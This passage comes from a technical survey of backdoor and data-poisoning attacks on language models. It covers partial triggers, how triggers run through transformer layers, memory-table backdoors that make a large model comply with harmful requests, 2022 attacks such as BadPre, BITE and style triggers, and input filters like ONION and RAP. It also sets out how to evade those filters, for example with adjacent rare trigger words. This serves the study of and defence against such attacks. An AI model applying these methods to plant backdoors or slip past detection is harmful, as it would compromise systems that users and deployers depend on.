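Attackers who leave out such counterexamples still get imprecise triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this in backdoored Gemma 3, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, five tokens in all, and the target output was a fixed hostile sentence. For each length from zero to five, the team drew 100 random samples of that many trigger tokens and tested them on new prompts.

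In the small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and even a vertical bar could be enough. The Llama models often responded once three or more of the tokens were present, while the Phi models needed a closer match. Some models also reacted to strings with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link with model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor cannot predict how closely a string must match the trigger. Their scanner for backdoored models relies on inexact triggers being easier to find, since a partial match is often enough to expose the backdoor.

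*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, July 2026) found similar behaviour in two chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. The team tested ten shortened versions of each of three triggers. The table shows a selection, with the share of 50 harmful requests that the model answered for each.

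| Text inserted | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" (full trigger) | 66% | 38% |
| "OpenAI" | 64% | 44% |
| "Current year: 2024" (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the difference between "OpenAI" and the full phrase could be chance. The drop from "BadMagic" to "gic" is too large to be chance. The lower rates are hard to interpret without the rate for requests that contain no trigger, because fine-tuning on harmful requests can weaken a model's refusals in general. The alternative triggers that Li and colleagues tested were all fragments of the original, so the experiment supports the claim that part of a trigger often works, but not their broader conclusion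 that the trigger's surface form hardly matters.

They draw the same conclusion about position, but their results only partly support it. "BadMagic" worked on 70% of requests when placed at the start of the Llama prompt, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end. The rate for "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66% at the start to 18% at the end.

### How a network assembles a trigger

All the recent models in this section are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token's position, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to its values. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP, a small network that transforms the numbers at each position separately. In a generative model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position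 can combine information from the whole prompt.

Researchers can study this process using a harmless backdoor in the Gaperon models, from the French research institute Inria. The developers planted two triggers during pre-training, each made of three Latin words. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other trigger makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

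The main research tool is activation patching. Researchers run the model once with the trigger and once with a corrupted version of it, then repeat the corrupted run with one component's output copied from the first. If French returns, that component carries part of the signal. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measured the effect as

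$$
\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}},
$$

where $D$ is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. If $D$ is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the corrupted version, a component that raises it to 3.1 has a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 63%.

In the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model, attention heads in the early layers gathered the trigger at the last position, mostly between layers 3 and 7. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important together accounted for 20% to 25%. The middle layers then carried the signal forward without visibly adding to it. In the last layer, the MLP turned the signal into higher scores for French words, with a recovery of about 62%.

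The signal was hard to recognise as it passed through the layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify text as French or English from a layer's activations. In most of the middle and later layers, the probes labelled the triggered text English. Yet corrupting the last position at any layer removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, so the signal must have been present at that position in every layer. They describe it as lying at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. That claim is weaker than the probe result because they found no stable French–English direction in layers 16 to 29.

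The way the trigger is assembled may explain why word order matters so little. The table shows how often the trigger worked for each order of its three words, A, B and C.

| Order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens, which breaks up the words, had a far greater effect than reordering the words. Only 12% of the shuffled prompts made the model prefer French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Kulumba and colleagues propose that early heads first recognise each word from its tokens in the right order, then add the three results together at the last position. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so under this proposal word order should not matter. It does not explain the lower rate for the fully reversed order, though they suggest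 that reversal may put words in positions that are unusual for later heads. All six orders contained all three words, so this test does not show whether two would be enough.

The backdoor also uses some of the attention heads that the model uses for ordinary language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They listed the ten heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing a text already in French or German. Depending on the model and language, three to six heads were on both lists, where chance would give almost none. Disabling the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German text, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this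 to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce the same output.

A defender who looks for an isolated, abnormal component could therefore miss this kind of backdoor. Finding a component that reacts to the trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features that identified the French trigger almost perfectly in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control over the switch to French. Switching off a selected group of these reduced French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, while strengthening a single one made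 the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French.

Antoun and colleagues chose these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor could not do without knowing the trigger. They also trained autoencoders on text with the trigger removed. These still yielded features that switched the output language, but tracing the path from the trigger to the switch required examples that contained the trigger.

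### A memory addressed by token sequences

Some recent models can recognise a short sequence without assembling it through attention heads. In Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the last few tokens at each position serve as an address in a large table of learned numbers. The same short sequence always retrieves the same rows. If $e$ is the retrieved content and $h$ the current state of the residual stream, the model computes a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and a contribution $v$:

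$$
\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{N(h)\cdot N(W_k e)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad v=\alpha\,W_o e .
$$

$N$ rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, $d$ is the length of the list, and $W_k$ and $W_o$ are learned tables of weights. The model blends the result across neighbouring positions, then adds it to the residual stream. A rare combination of common tokens can have memory rows almost to itself, just as a rare token has an embedding row that ordinary text hardly uses.

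Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, planted a backdoor in such a memory and left the rest of the network unchanged. Their test model had only 14.2 million parameters and chose one of five tools. The trigger was six tokens long. They changed the 72 memory rows that sequences inside the trigger retrieve, and also the weights that process retrieved content. The backdoor activated on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of matching inputs without it.

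They then changed one step at a time while the trigger stayed in the input.

| Change to the backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96.6% |
| Look up the addresses of the matching clean input | 0.13% |
| Retrieve the original, unaltered content | 0.15% |
| Close the gates at the trigger's positions | 0.32% |
| Keep the altered content, restore the original gates | 95.1% |
| Keep the altered gates, restore the original processed content | 8.9% |

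The backdoor therefore depended on the lookup, the content and an open gate, and most of the attacker's instruction was in the content. Copying the memory's outputs into a clean model reproduced the full 96.6%. The experiment did not test partial triggers, and the trigger's tokens never occurred in ordinary inputs, so it does not show how well a combination of common tokens would work as a trigger.

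Fogel and colleagues also attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters and a similar memory, released in August 2026. With a gibberish trigger, the attacked model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one test set and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without the trigger. The attack changed 0.019% of the parameters, all in the part that processes retrieved content. It left the memory table unchanged, so a defender who compared only the table with the original would have found no difference.

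## The attacks of 2022: new routes for rare words, and triggers that read naturally

Around 2022, research on text backdoors moved in two directions. Some researchers kept rare tokens such as "cf" and found new ways to get them into a victim's model. Others gave up such tokens because filters for out-of-place words had become good at catching them. This work predates the spread of chat models, and most of the attacked models were BERT and its relatives, which have at most a few hundred million parameters. Two of the six attacks described here first appeared in 2021.

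### A pre-trained model that fails at other people's tasks

Kurita and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the victim's intended task. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption. Their attacker downloads BERT, trains it further on a mixture of clean and poisoned text, and uploads the result for anyone to use. Systems that victims build on it inherit the backdoor.

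Pre-training teaches BERT to fill in hidden words. To make poisoned examples, Chen and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, inserted one of five rare tokens at a random position, and replaced the correct answer with a random word. The sentence doesn't help predict a random word, so the loss is lowest when the model makes the same vague guess every time. This probably teaches the network to discard the content of any sentence that contains a trigger, so that a classifier built on top gets little information about the sentence.

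The table shows five of the ten tasks they tested. All scores run from 0 to 100, and those for the first three tasks are accuracies.

| Task | Clean model, with trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels (SST-2) | 92.2 | 92.4 | 51.3 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? Two labels | 90.1 | 90.5 | 50.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? Three labels | 83.9 | 83.4 | 33.0 |
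| Finding names in a text | 88.0 | 90.6 | 40.9 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 75.0 | 72.4 | 60.9 |

With a trigger, the three classifiers did about as well as guessing. The attack had almost no effect when it replaced the hidden word with its antonym instead of a random word. For example, the film-review classifier still scored 92.3 with the trigger. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts. The antonym also depends on the sentence, so this kind of poison does not train the network to ignore the content.

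BadPre makes a model fail, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer it gives. *UOR* (2023) objects that this differs from a backdoor attack, which should activate a specific label. An attacker can partly remedy this, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes, by waiting until the victim has fine-tuned the model, then trying the planted triggers one by one to find one that always gives the desired label.

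### Triggers that carry over to prompts

Prompt-based learning, a popular method at the time, turned classification into the fill-in-the-blank task used in pre-training. For example, a film review might follow the words "It was a ___ movie", and the label depends on whether the model gives a higher probability to "good" or "bad" in the blank. Fine-tuning such a classifier takes few examples and changes the model little, so a backdoor is more likely to survive.

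The attacker in the study by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, again publishes a pre-trained model, this time RoBERTa-large. Each trigger $t_i$ has its own fixed list of 1,024 numbers, $v_i$. The attacker trains the model to produce that list at the blank whenever the trigger is present, whatever the rest of the text says, by minimising

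$$
L_B=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert F(x,t_i)-v_i\big\rVert_2 .
$$

Here $K$ is the number of triggers, $D$ is a set of sentences that each contain a blank, and $F(x,t_i)$ is the model's output at the blank when trigger $t_i$ is in sentence $x$. Adding the ordinary pre-training loss to this one preserves the model's normal behaviour. One training pass over 30,000 sentences was enough.

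The attacker cannot know which label a given list will produce, because the classifier does not exist yet. Xu and colleagues therefore used six rare tokens whose lists form three pairs of opposites. If the classifier's last step is linear, the score for "good" minus the score for "bad" is $a\cdot v$, where $v$ is the trigger's list and $a$ comes from the classifier's weights. The opposite list gives $-a\cdot v$, so one trigger in each pair produces "good" and the other "bad".

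The average success rate over six datasets, including fake news and hate speech, was 99.5%. The victims fine-tuned on 16 or 64 examples per label, and using up to 128 made little difference. In fake-review detection, clean accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 85.9% for a clean model. However, an attack counted as successful if any of the six triggers caused an error, so an attacker with only one try would probably do worse. In the dataset with four news topics, any wrong label counted, even if it wasn't the one the attacker wanted.

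This way of counting also makes input filters look weak. Removing outlier words lowered the success rate on SST-2 only to 79.7%, but the filter may still have caught most triggers. If it missed each trigger 23% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of six would get through in about 79% of cases.

Xu and colleagues also searched a RoBERTa model with no planted backdoor for phrases that had a similar effect. Some of the phrases they found look like leftover web page text, such as "Videos Loading Replay". Sets of five-token phrases caused errors in 49.9% of cases, compared with about 18% for random words. Unlike the backdoor triggers, these phrases became less effective when the victim used more training examples, and similar phrases barely affected classifiers that did not use prompts.

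Both attacks assumed that a person writes the prompt in words. *BadPrompt* (2022) extended the threat by directly attacking prompts made of learned numbers.

### One participant among many

In federated learning, many parties train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few participants, each trains it on its own data, and the server combines the changes they send back. A malicious participant controls its own training completely but sees nobody else's data.

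Averaging many participants' updates should dilute a backdoor. To help the backdoor survive, Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, changed only the embedding rows of rare tokens, which honest participants barely update. Suppose one of ten participants in a round raises a number in the row for "cf" by 5 while the other nine leave it alone. The average change is 0.5, a tenth of the original, but no honest participant reverses it.

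The rest of the network still changes from round to round, and the altered row has to keep working with it, so the attacker adjusts the row using versions of the shared model received in several rounds. This raised the final success rate by 0.9 to 9.7 percentage points, depending on the dataset and how unevenly the participants' data was distributed.

The experiments used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 100 participants, ten per round. When 0.5% of participants were malicious, the backdoor's success rate on SST-2 was 98.2% to 99.1%. When 1% were malicious, its success rate on a collection of posts about 20 topics was 86.9% to 98.4%. Clean accuracy was almost the same as without an attack, so checking each participant's model on a validation set would not expose the attacker.

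Yoo and Kwak also report more than 90% success on SST-2 with 0.1% of participants malicious. With 100 participants, 0.1% is a tenth of a participant, so they simulated this by letting the attacker join once every 100 rounds. Training lasted 200 rounds, so about two poisoned contributions were enough. Text generation was harder to attack. Attempts to make a headline-generation model output one chosen fake headline word for word had a 63% success rate with 3% of participants malicious, and 85% with 5%.

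Limiting the overall size of each participant's changes did little to stop the attack, because it alters so few parameters. Taking the median worked much better. In the example above, the median of nine zeros and one 5 is 0, so the attack disappears. Raising the share of attackers to 20% noticeably improved their success, but Yoo and Kwak consider so large a share unrealistic. The median's main drawback was that training took four to five times as long.

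### Many ordinary words instead of one odd one

The three attacks above all leave a strange token in the text. Ordinary data poisoning often also leaves visibly wrong labels, such as "positive" on a hostile review. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only training examples that already have the target label, so every label stays correct.

Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, combined clean labels with everyday words. Their attack strengthens slight statistical links between a label and many words at once. It measures each link with a z-score:

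$$
z(w)=\frac{\hat p(w)-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/f(w)}} .
$$

Here $f(w)$ is the number of training examples that contain word $w$, $\hat p(w)$ is the share of those examples that have the target label, and $p_0$ is that label's share of the whole training set. A word with no link to the label scores about 0.

Suppose half of a training set is positive, and "actually" occurs in 100 sentences, 50 of them positive. Its z-score is 0. If an attacker adds the word to 30 more positive sentences, 80 of the 130 sentences containing it are positive, and the score rises to 2.6. Gupta and colleagues used a version of SST-2 with 6,920 training sentences, so an attacker who poisons 1% of the data can alter 69 sentences.

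The attack first uses another language model to find words that would fit naturally at each position. It picks the word whose z-score could rise most, makes all the edits that introduce this word, and repeats the process until no remaining word can reach a positive score. Later, the attacker edits an input in the same way, working through the list of trigger words. In one example, where the list starts with "just" and "really", the edits add both words to a complaint about disliking a movie and change "movie" to "film".

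The table compares BITE with two earlier attacks on SST-2. Each attack could alter only 1% of the training data and had to keep the labels correct. One of the earlier attacks rewrites sentences in the style of the Bible, and the other rewrites them in a rare grammatical structure. A clean model was 91.3% accurate.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Automatic naturalness score (higher is better) | Suspicion among human readers (lower is better) |
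|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 17.0% | 91.6% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Rare sentence structure | 30.9% | 91.7% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Many ordinary words (BITE) | 62.8% | 91.8% | 0.60 | 0.61 |

BITE was far more effective than the style attack and almost as inconspicuous to human readers. But it needs accurate word counts, and its success rate fell to 32.3% when the attacker knew only the examples they contributed. Some of the successes may also be due to the edits themselves rather than the backdoor. The number of words changed can reach 35% of the sentence's word count, and human raters gave the attack 0.78 on label consistency, which measures whether a sentence keeps its original label after the edits.

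### Style as a trigger

A trigger can also be a writing style. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented LISM, which uses a style-transfer model to rewrite sentences in a chosen style while largely keeping their meaning. The attacker rewrites some training examples this way and pairs them with the target output, then activates the backdoor by rewriting an input in the same style. Each sentence gets its own paraphrase, so the poisoned texts need not share any unusual word or phrase that a filter could find. They tested LISM with three styles on five model architectures and three security tasks, and reported that it remained effective and hard to detect under three possible countermeasures.

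Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) had already used style transfer for backdoors in *Mind the Style of Text!*. Sheng and colleagues list a success rate of 94.7% for that attack on BERT and SST-2, with clean accuracy 3.1 points lower at 88.6%. The same attack reached only 17.0% in the BITE comparison, where the attacker could not change labels or poison more than 1% of the data, and 31.5% when that share was raised to 5%. These success rates include errors that a clean model would also make, which Shen and colleagues subtract.

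Qi and colleagues chose a style by training a classifier for each candidate to tell rewritten sentences from originals, then picking the style that was easiest to recognise. An easily recognised style makes a reliable trigger, but a defender who suspects that style can also test for it easily.

A style trigger can also be a dialect that real people use. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) investigated African American Vernacular English as a trigger. Anyone who writes in that dialect could activate such a backdoor without knowing it, which suits an attacker who wants to harm those users but not one who wants to keep the backdoor secret.

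### No inserted trigger at all

*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that leaves the input unchanged. The attacker chooses one test sentence in advance, such as a negative review, and adds to the training data correctly labelled positive examples whose representations in the model are close to that sentence's.

BERT summarises each sentence as a list of numbers, $h(x)$, from which a classifier computes the label. The attacker takes the 300 positive training sentences whose lists are closest to that of the chosen sentence $x_t$, and looks for a reworded version $x'$ of each that comes closer still:

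$$
\min_{x'}\ \lVert h(x')-h(x_t)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(x',x)\ge\delta,\ \ \mathrm{PPL}(x')\le\epsilon .
$$

The two conditions keep the new version similar in meaning to the original $x$ and limit its perplexity. A genetic algorithm searches for this version by swapping single words for synonyms, combining pairs of the resulting sentences word by word, favouring those closest to the target, and repeating. In one example from a dataset of offensive posts, "people are sick of books from crooks" became "people are sick of book from miscreants". This cut the distance to the target from 27.2 to 21.4, closer than the nearest genuine training example, which was 25.3 away.

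Over 300 attempts with the smaller version of BERT, the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time on SST-2. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean text was 89.7%, compared with 92.3% for a clean model. About 40 poisoned sentences were enough. On news topics, the success rate was 92.8%.

Human annotators found these sentences hard to spot among clean ones. Gan and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 clean ones and asked annotators which ones a machine had written. They scored the answers with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The average was 57 for this attack, 65 for sentences with a rare structure and 81 for those with a rare word. Guessing at random in the right proportions would score about 50. The attack's sentences had an average perplexity of 213, compared with 235 for clean sentences and 478 for those with rare-word triggers.

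The results depend on a setting that favours the attacker. The attacker measured distances with a copy of BERT fine-tuned on the original training set. During the poisoned training, Gan and colleagues froze BERT and trained only the small classifier on top, so the distances could not shift as they would if the victim trained the whole network.

The attack also fits the definition of a backdoor poorly, because it has no reusable trigger. A success rate of 98% means that in 98% of separate attacks, the model misclassified the one sentence chosen for that attack. Gan and colleagues suggested rewording new inputs until they resemble the chosen sentence, but did not test this.

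### What each attack leaves behind

The success rates in the table measure different things. The BadPre entry is a loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues counted any error from any of six triggers, and Gan and colleagues counted separately prepared attacks. The last column lists what a defender might still notice.

| Attack | Form of trigger | Access needed | Success | Remaining anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
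| BadPre | One of five rare tokens | Publish a pre-trained model | SST-2 accuracy falls to 51.3% | Odd token in the input |
| Xu and colleagues | One of six rare tokens | Publish a pre-trained model | 99.5% over six datasets | Odd token; near-identical output at the blank |
| Yoo and Kwak | One or three rare tokens | Control 0.5% of participants | 98.2–99.1% on SST-2 | Odd token; large change to a row that others leave alone |
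| BITE | Many ordinary words | Alter 1% of training data; know its word counts | 62.8% on SST-2 | Words with a skewed share of one label |
| Style: LISM and Qi and colleagues | A way of writing | Alter training data | 94.7% on SST-2 for the 2021 attack; 17.0% with 1% of the data and correct labels | A recognisable style tied to one label |
| Gan and colleagues | None; one chosen sentence | Alter under 1% of training data; know the model and data | 98.0% on SST-2 | Training examples unusually close to a sentence with another label |

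With natural triggers, the anomaly shows up only across many training examples, not in any individual text. Defences can look for it there. BITE's companion defence, for instance, deletes words with high z-scores before training. For a user who has only the finished model, a natural trigger is harder to notice than "cf" and at least as hard to find.

### Natural triggers did not replace rare ones

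Under the same conditions, natural triggers were usually less effective. Gupta and colleagues left fixed words and sentences out of their comparison because these succeed almost every time, whereas BITE failed on more than a third of SST-2 inputs. Natural triggers also tend to need more poisoned examples. Li and colleagues made this point about sentence-level triggers in general in their 2021 review, but the fixed sentence that Dai and Chen used is an exception. At poisoning rates up to 2%, sentences of 15 words worked better than shorter ones. The difference seems to be that a style or a loose set of words looks different in each example, so the model needs more examples to learn what they have in common.

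Larger models have narrowed this gap. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) used an emotional tone to backdoor four chat models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. On two classification datasets, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, with little change in clean accuracy. Competing attacks that used a token, a scenario or a sentence structure also succeeded often, so success rates no longer distinguish natural triggers from artificial ones.

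Precision is harder to judge from these tests. The two datasets contain news items and short factual questions, where an emotional tone is rare, much as "cf" is rare in film reviews. That tone would be common among complaints to a customer-service chatbot, so high clean accuracy on news does not rule out ordinary text activating the backdoor elsewhere.

Naturalness scores also need to be read with caution. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) found that the automatic scores common in earlier work disagree with human judgement. A text with low perplexity would pass a perplexity filter but may still seem strange to a human reader.

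Fixed strings remained the usual test case. *Learning to Poison Large Language Models for Downstream Manipulation* (2024) still included "cf" as a baseline for large models, alongside style and sentence structure. In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues, and Fogel and colleagues all planted fixed strings. This is probably partly because a fixed string makes a detector's answer easy to check. PICCOLO and DBS, two 2022 methods that search a classifier for its trigger, return candidate tokens, which a researcher can compare directly with a planted string but not with a style.

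## Spotting a trigger in an incoming text

A fixed rare token is easiest to detect when someone uses it. Some filters analyze the language of the incoming text and don't need access to the suspect model. Others change the text slightly and check how the model's output changes.

### Deleting the word that does not fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, introduced the outlier-word removal that later attackers tried to evade with natural triggers. Before a text reaches the classifier, a separate language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, computes its perplexity $p_0$. The filter then removes the first word, computes the perplexity of what is left, puts the word back, and does the same for every other word. The score of word $i$ is

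$$
f_i=p_0-p_i ,
$$

where $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. A large positive score means that the text reads much better without it. The filter deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

The paper's example sentence is "I really love cf this 3D movie". The perplexities below are illustrative. The full sentence has a perplexity of 600.

| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Score |
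|---|---|---|
| I | 640 | −40 |
| really | 570 | 30 |
| love | 720 | −120 |
| cf | 90 | 510 |
| this | 680 | −80 |
| 3D | 480 | 120 |
| movie | 650 | −50 |

The filter deletes only "cf" at a threshold of 200. At 100, it also deletes "3D", an unusual word that isn't a trigger, though the classifier could still use "really love".

The threshold is the filter's only setting. Qi and colleagues chose the lowest value that preserved accuracy on clean validation text. Long texts need a lower threshold because a single word changes their perplexity less. In the earlier 100-token review, "cf" would score only about 1.2. It would still stand out, because a word with a probability of one in a thousand would score about 0.5.

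The tests covered film reviews (SST-2), offensive tweets and news topics. The attacked models were BERT, BERT after further fine-tuning on clean data, and a BiLSTM (an older network that processes text in both directions). Three of the five attacks inserted single types of trigger word: one used rare words, one fairly common words and one very common words. The fourth was Kurita and colleagues' attack, designed to survive fine-tuning, and the fifth inserted a fixed sentence. Across all combinations, the filter lowered attack success by an average of 56 percentage points, although the paper's introduction gives a more cautious "over 40%". Clean accuracy fell by about one point.

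The table shows how often each attack on BERT still succeeded after filtering, without further fine-tuning. Before filtering, every rate was above 93%.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 38% | 53% | 52% |
| Fairly common words | 33% | 23% | 13% |
| Very common words | 39% | 23% | 13% |
| Fixed sentence | 76% | 59% | 37% |

Surprisingly, rare words survived the filter better than common ones on tweets and news. The word attacks inserted one trigger word into each film review, three into each tweet and five into each news item. A single rare word that gets past the filter is probably enough to activate the backdoor, while common words may have to appear together.

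For the rare-word attack on film reviews, Qi and colleagues found that the filter removed the trigger from 690 of 912 poisoned sentences. The backdoor worked on all of the remaining 222, regardless of how many ordinary words the filter had deleted from them. When the trigger was removed, the classifier still labelled 18% of the negative sentences positive, but it misclassified about 9% of ordinary test sentences anyway.

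The filter deleted an average of 0.63 words per clean sentence and left 71% of clean sentences unchanged. Most of the deleted words were rare. In one poisoned review, the filter removed both the trigger "mn" and the word "screen". By Qi and colleagues' counts, the classifier was right on 90% of the unchanged sentences and about 82% of those that lost at least one word, though they see no link between the number of deleted words and accuracy. Sentences with unusual words may be harder to classify, so the deletions may not have caused the whole gap.

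### Watching the classifier react

A working backdoor overrides everything else in the text. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) put a trigger into strings of 200 random words, and two backdoored classifiers of Amazon reviews labelled more than 99.5% of the strings positive.

An earlier method called STRIP randomly replaces many of a text's words, repeats this several times, and flags the text if its predicted label hardly varies. If the attacker used only one trigger word, the replacements may remove it, and the label then varies as it would for a clean text.

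RAP adds a word instead. The defender picks a label worth protecting, such as "not spam", and a rare word, such as "mb". The defender then adjusts only that word's embedding row, as in the single-row backdoor, until adding the word to a clean text lowers the probability of the protected label by a moderate amount. If $\Delta(x)$ is the fall in probability for text $x$, the adjustment minimises

$$
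L=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\lambda\,[c_{\text{low}}-\Delta(x)]_+ + [\Delta(x)-c_{\text{up}}]_+\Big],
$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term. That term penalises a fall smaller than $c_{\text{low}}$, for example 0.1. The other penalises a fall larger than $c_{\text{up}}$, because a very strong word would disturb poisoned texts too.

When a new text receives the protected label, the defender adds the word and runs the classifier again. Suppose the probability of "positive" falls from 0.96 to 0.80 for a sincere review, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for "Bad movie cf". If the filter rejects texts whose probability falls by less than 0.1, it accepts the sincere review and rejects the other. The defender sets this threshold by choosing what share of clean texts they are willing to reject by mistake.

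Yang and colleagues compared the three filters on BERT classifiers, with thresholds that allowed about 1% false alarms. The table shows the share of poisoned texts that got through.

| Texts | Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | Rare word | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| IMDb film reviews | Sentence | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
| Offensive tweets | Rare word | 10.8% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
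| Offensive tweets | Sentence | 29.9% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | Rare word | 72.8% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | Sentence | 82.8% | 98.7% | 0.1% |

RAP also takes less computation, because it needs two predictions per text, while ONION needs one perplexity for every word, or more than 200 for a typical IMDb review. RAP's worst result was on toxic comments, where it missed 9.7% of texts that used a single-row backdoor. It requires access to the model's embedding table and a good guess about which label the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues expect that an attacker could defeat RAP by training the model to resist added words in clean texts, which would close the gap that RAP measures.

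ONION performs poorly on offensive posts because insults and swear words are also rare, so the filter deletes them. Without those words, an offensive post looks harmless, which helps the attacker get the "inoffensive" label they wanted.

### When ordinary text looks odd

Perplexity can separate poisoned texts from clean ones only if the clean ones are fairly predictable. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li et al., 2023) reports average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, for several kinds of trigger.

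| Texts | News | Film reviews | Offensive-language tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 107 | 359 | 2,270 |
| With rare words inserted | 155 | 694 | 1,755 |
| Rewritten in a fixed sentence structure | 250 | 238 | 406 |
| With an extra sentence written by GPT-2 | 74 | 140 | 302 |

Inserting rare words nearly doubled the perplexity of film reviews, but poisoned tweets had lower perplexity than clean ones. This is probably because tweets are full of usernames, hashtags and misspellings, so a string such as "tq" is much less surprising there than in a tidy sentence. If the other probabilities stay the same, an inserted token lowers a text's perplexity whenever its probability is higher than one divided by that perplexity. For example, if a five-token tweet has a perplexity of 20,000, adding a token with a probability of one in 5,000 lowers it to about 15,900. A few extreme tweets like this can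 dominate an average.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple filter that discards any text above a perplexity limit. At a limit that discarded about 5% of clean texts, the filter discarded about 10% of film reviews containing rare trigger words. It discarded about 5% of tweets containing them, which is no better than chance. ONION, which scores each word separately, worked much better. It cut the success rate of the same attack from 100% to 33% on film reviews and to 53% on tweets.

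*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports a similar reversal in financial texts. The attacker's passages had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for clean passages. A filter for high perplexity missed all of the attacker's documents, and a filter for low perplexity would have penalised the most reliable clean ones.

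Names, typing errors, web addresses and program code all contain strings that a language model cannot predict. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds that harmless technical documentation, jargon and multilingual text can also score high. GPT-2 is especially likely to give multilingual text a high score because it learned mostly from English. A filter that relies on these scores therefore has trouble distinguishing an attacker from a customer who pastes in an error log or writes in Welsh.

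### Triggers that leave no single word to delete

An attacker can use rare words and still evade ONION by placing two of them side by side. Chen and colleagues tested this with BadPre. ONION reliably found a single trigger word, and accuracy returned to normal. With two trigger words, most of the poisoned sentences kept enough of the trigger to work.

Two adjacent trigger words can evade the filter because it scores each word by how much the perplexity falls when that word alone is deleted. For example, a ten-token sentence might have a perplexity of 50. Inserting a trigger word with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to 123, so the word scores 73. A language model assigns a higher probability to a meaningless string when it follows another, so a second trigger word placed directly after the first might have a probability of one in a hundred. Adding it lowers the perplexity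 to 121. Deleting either word now raises the perplexity to about 123, so both score about −2 and the filter keeps them.

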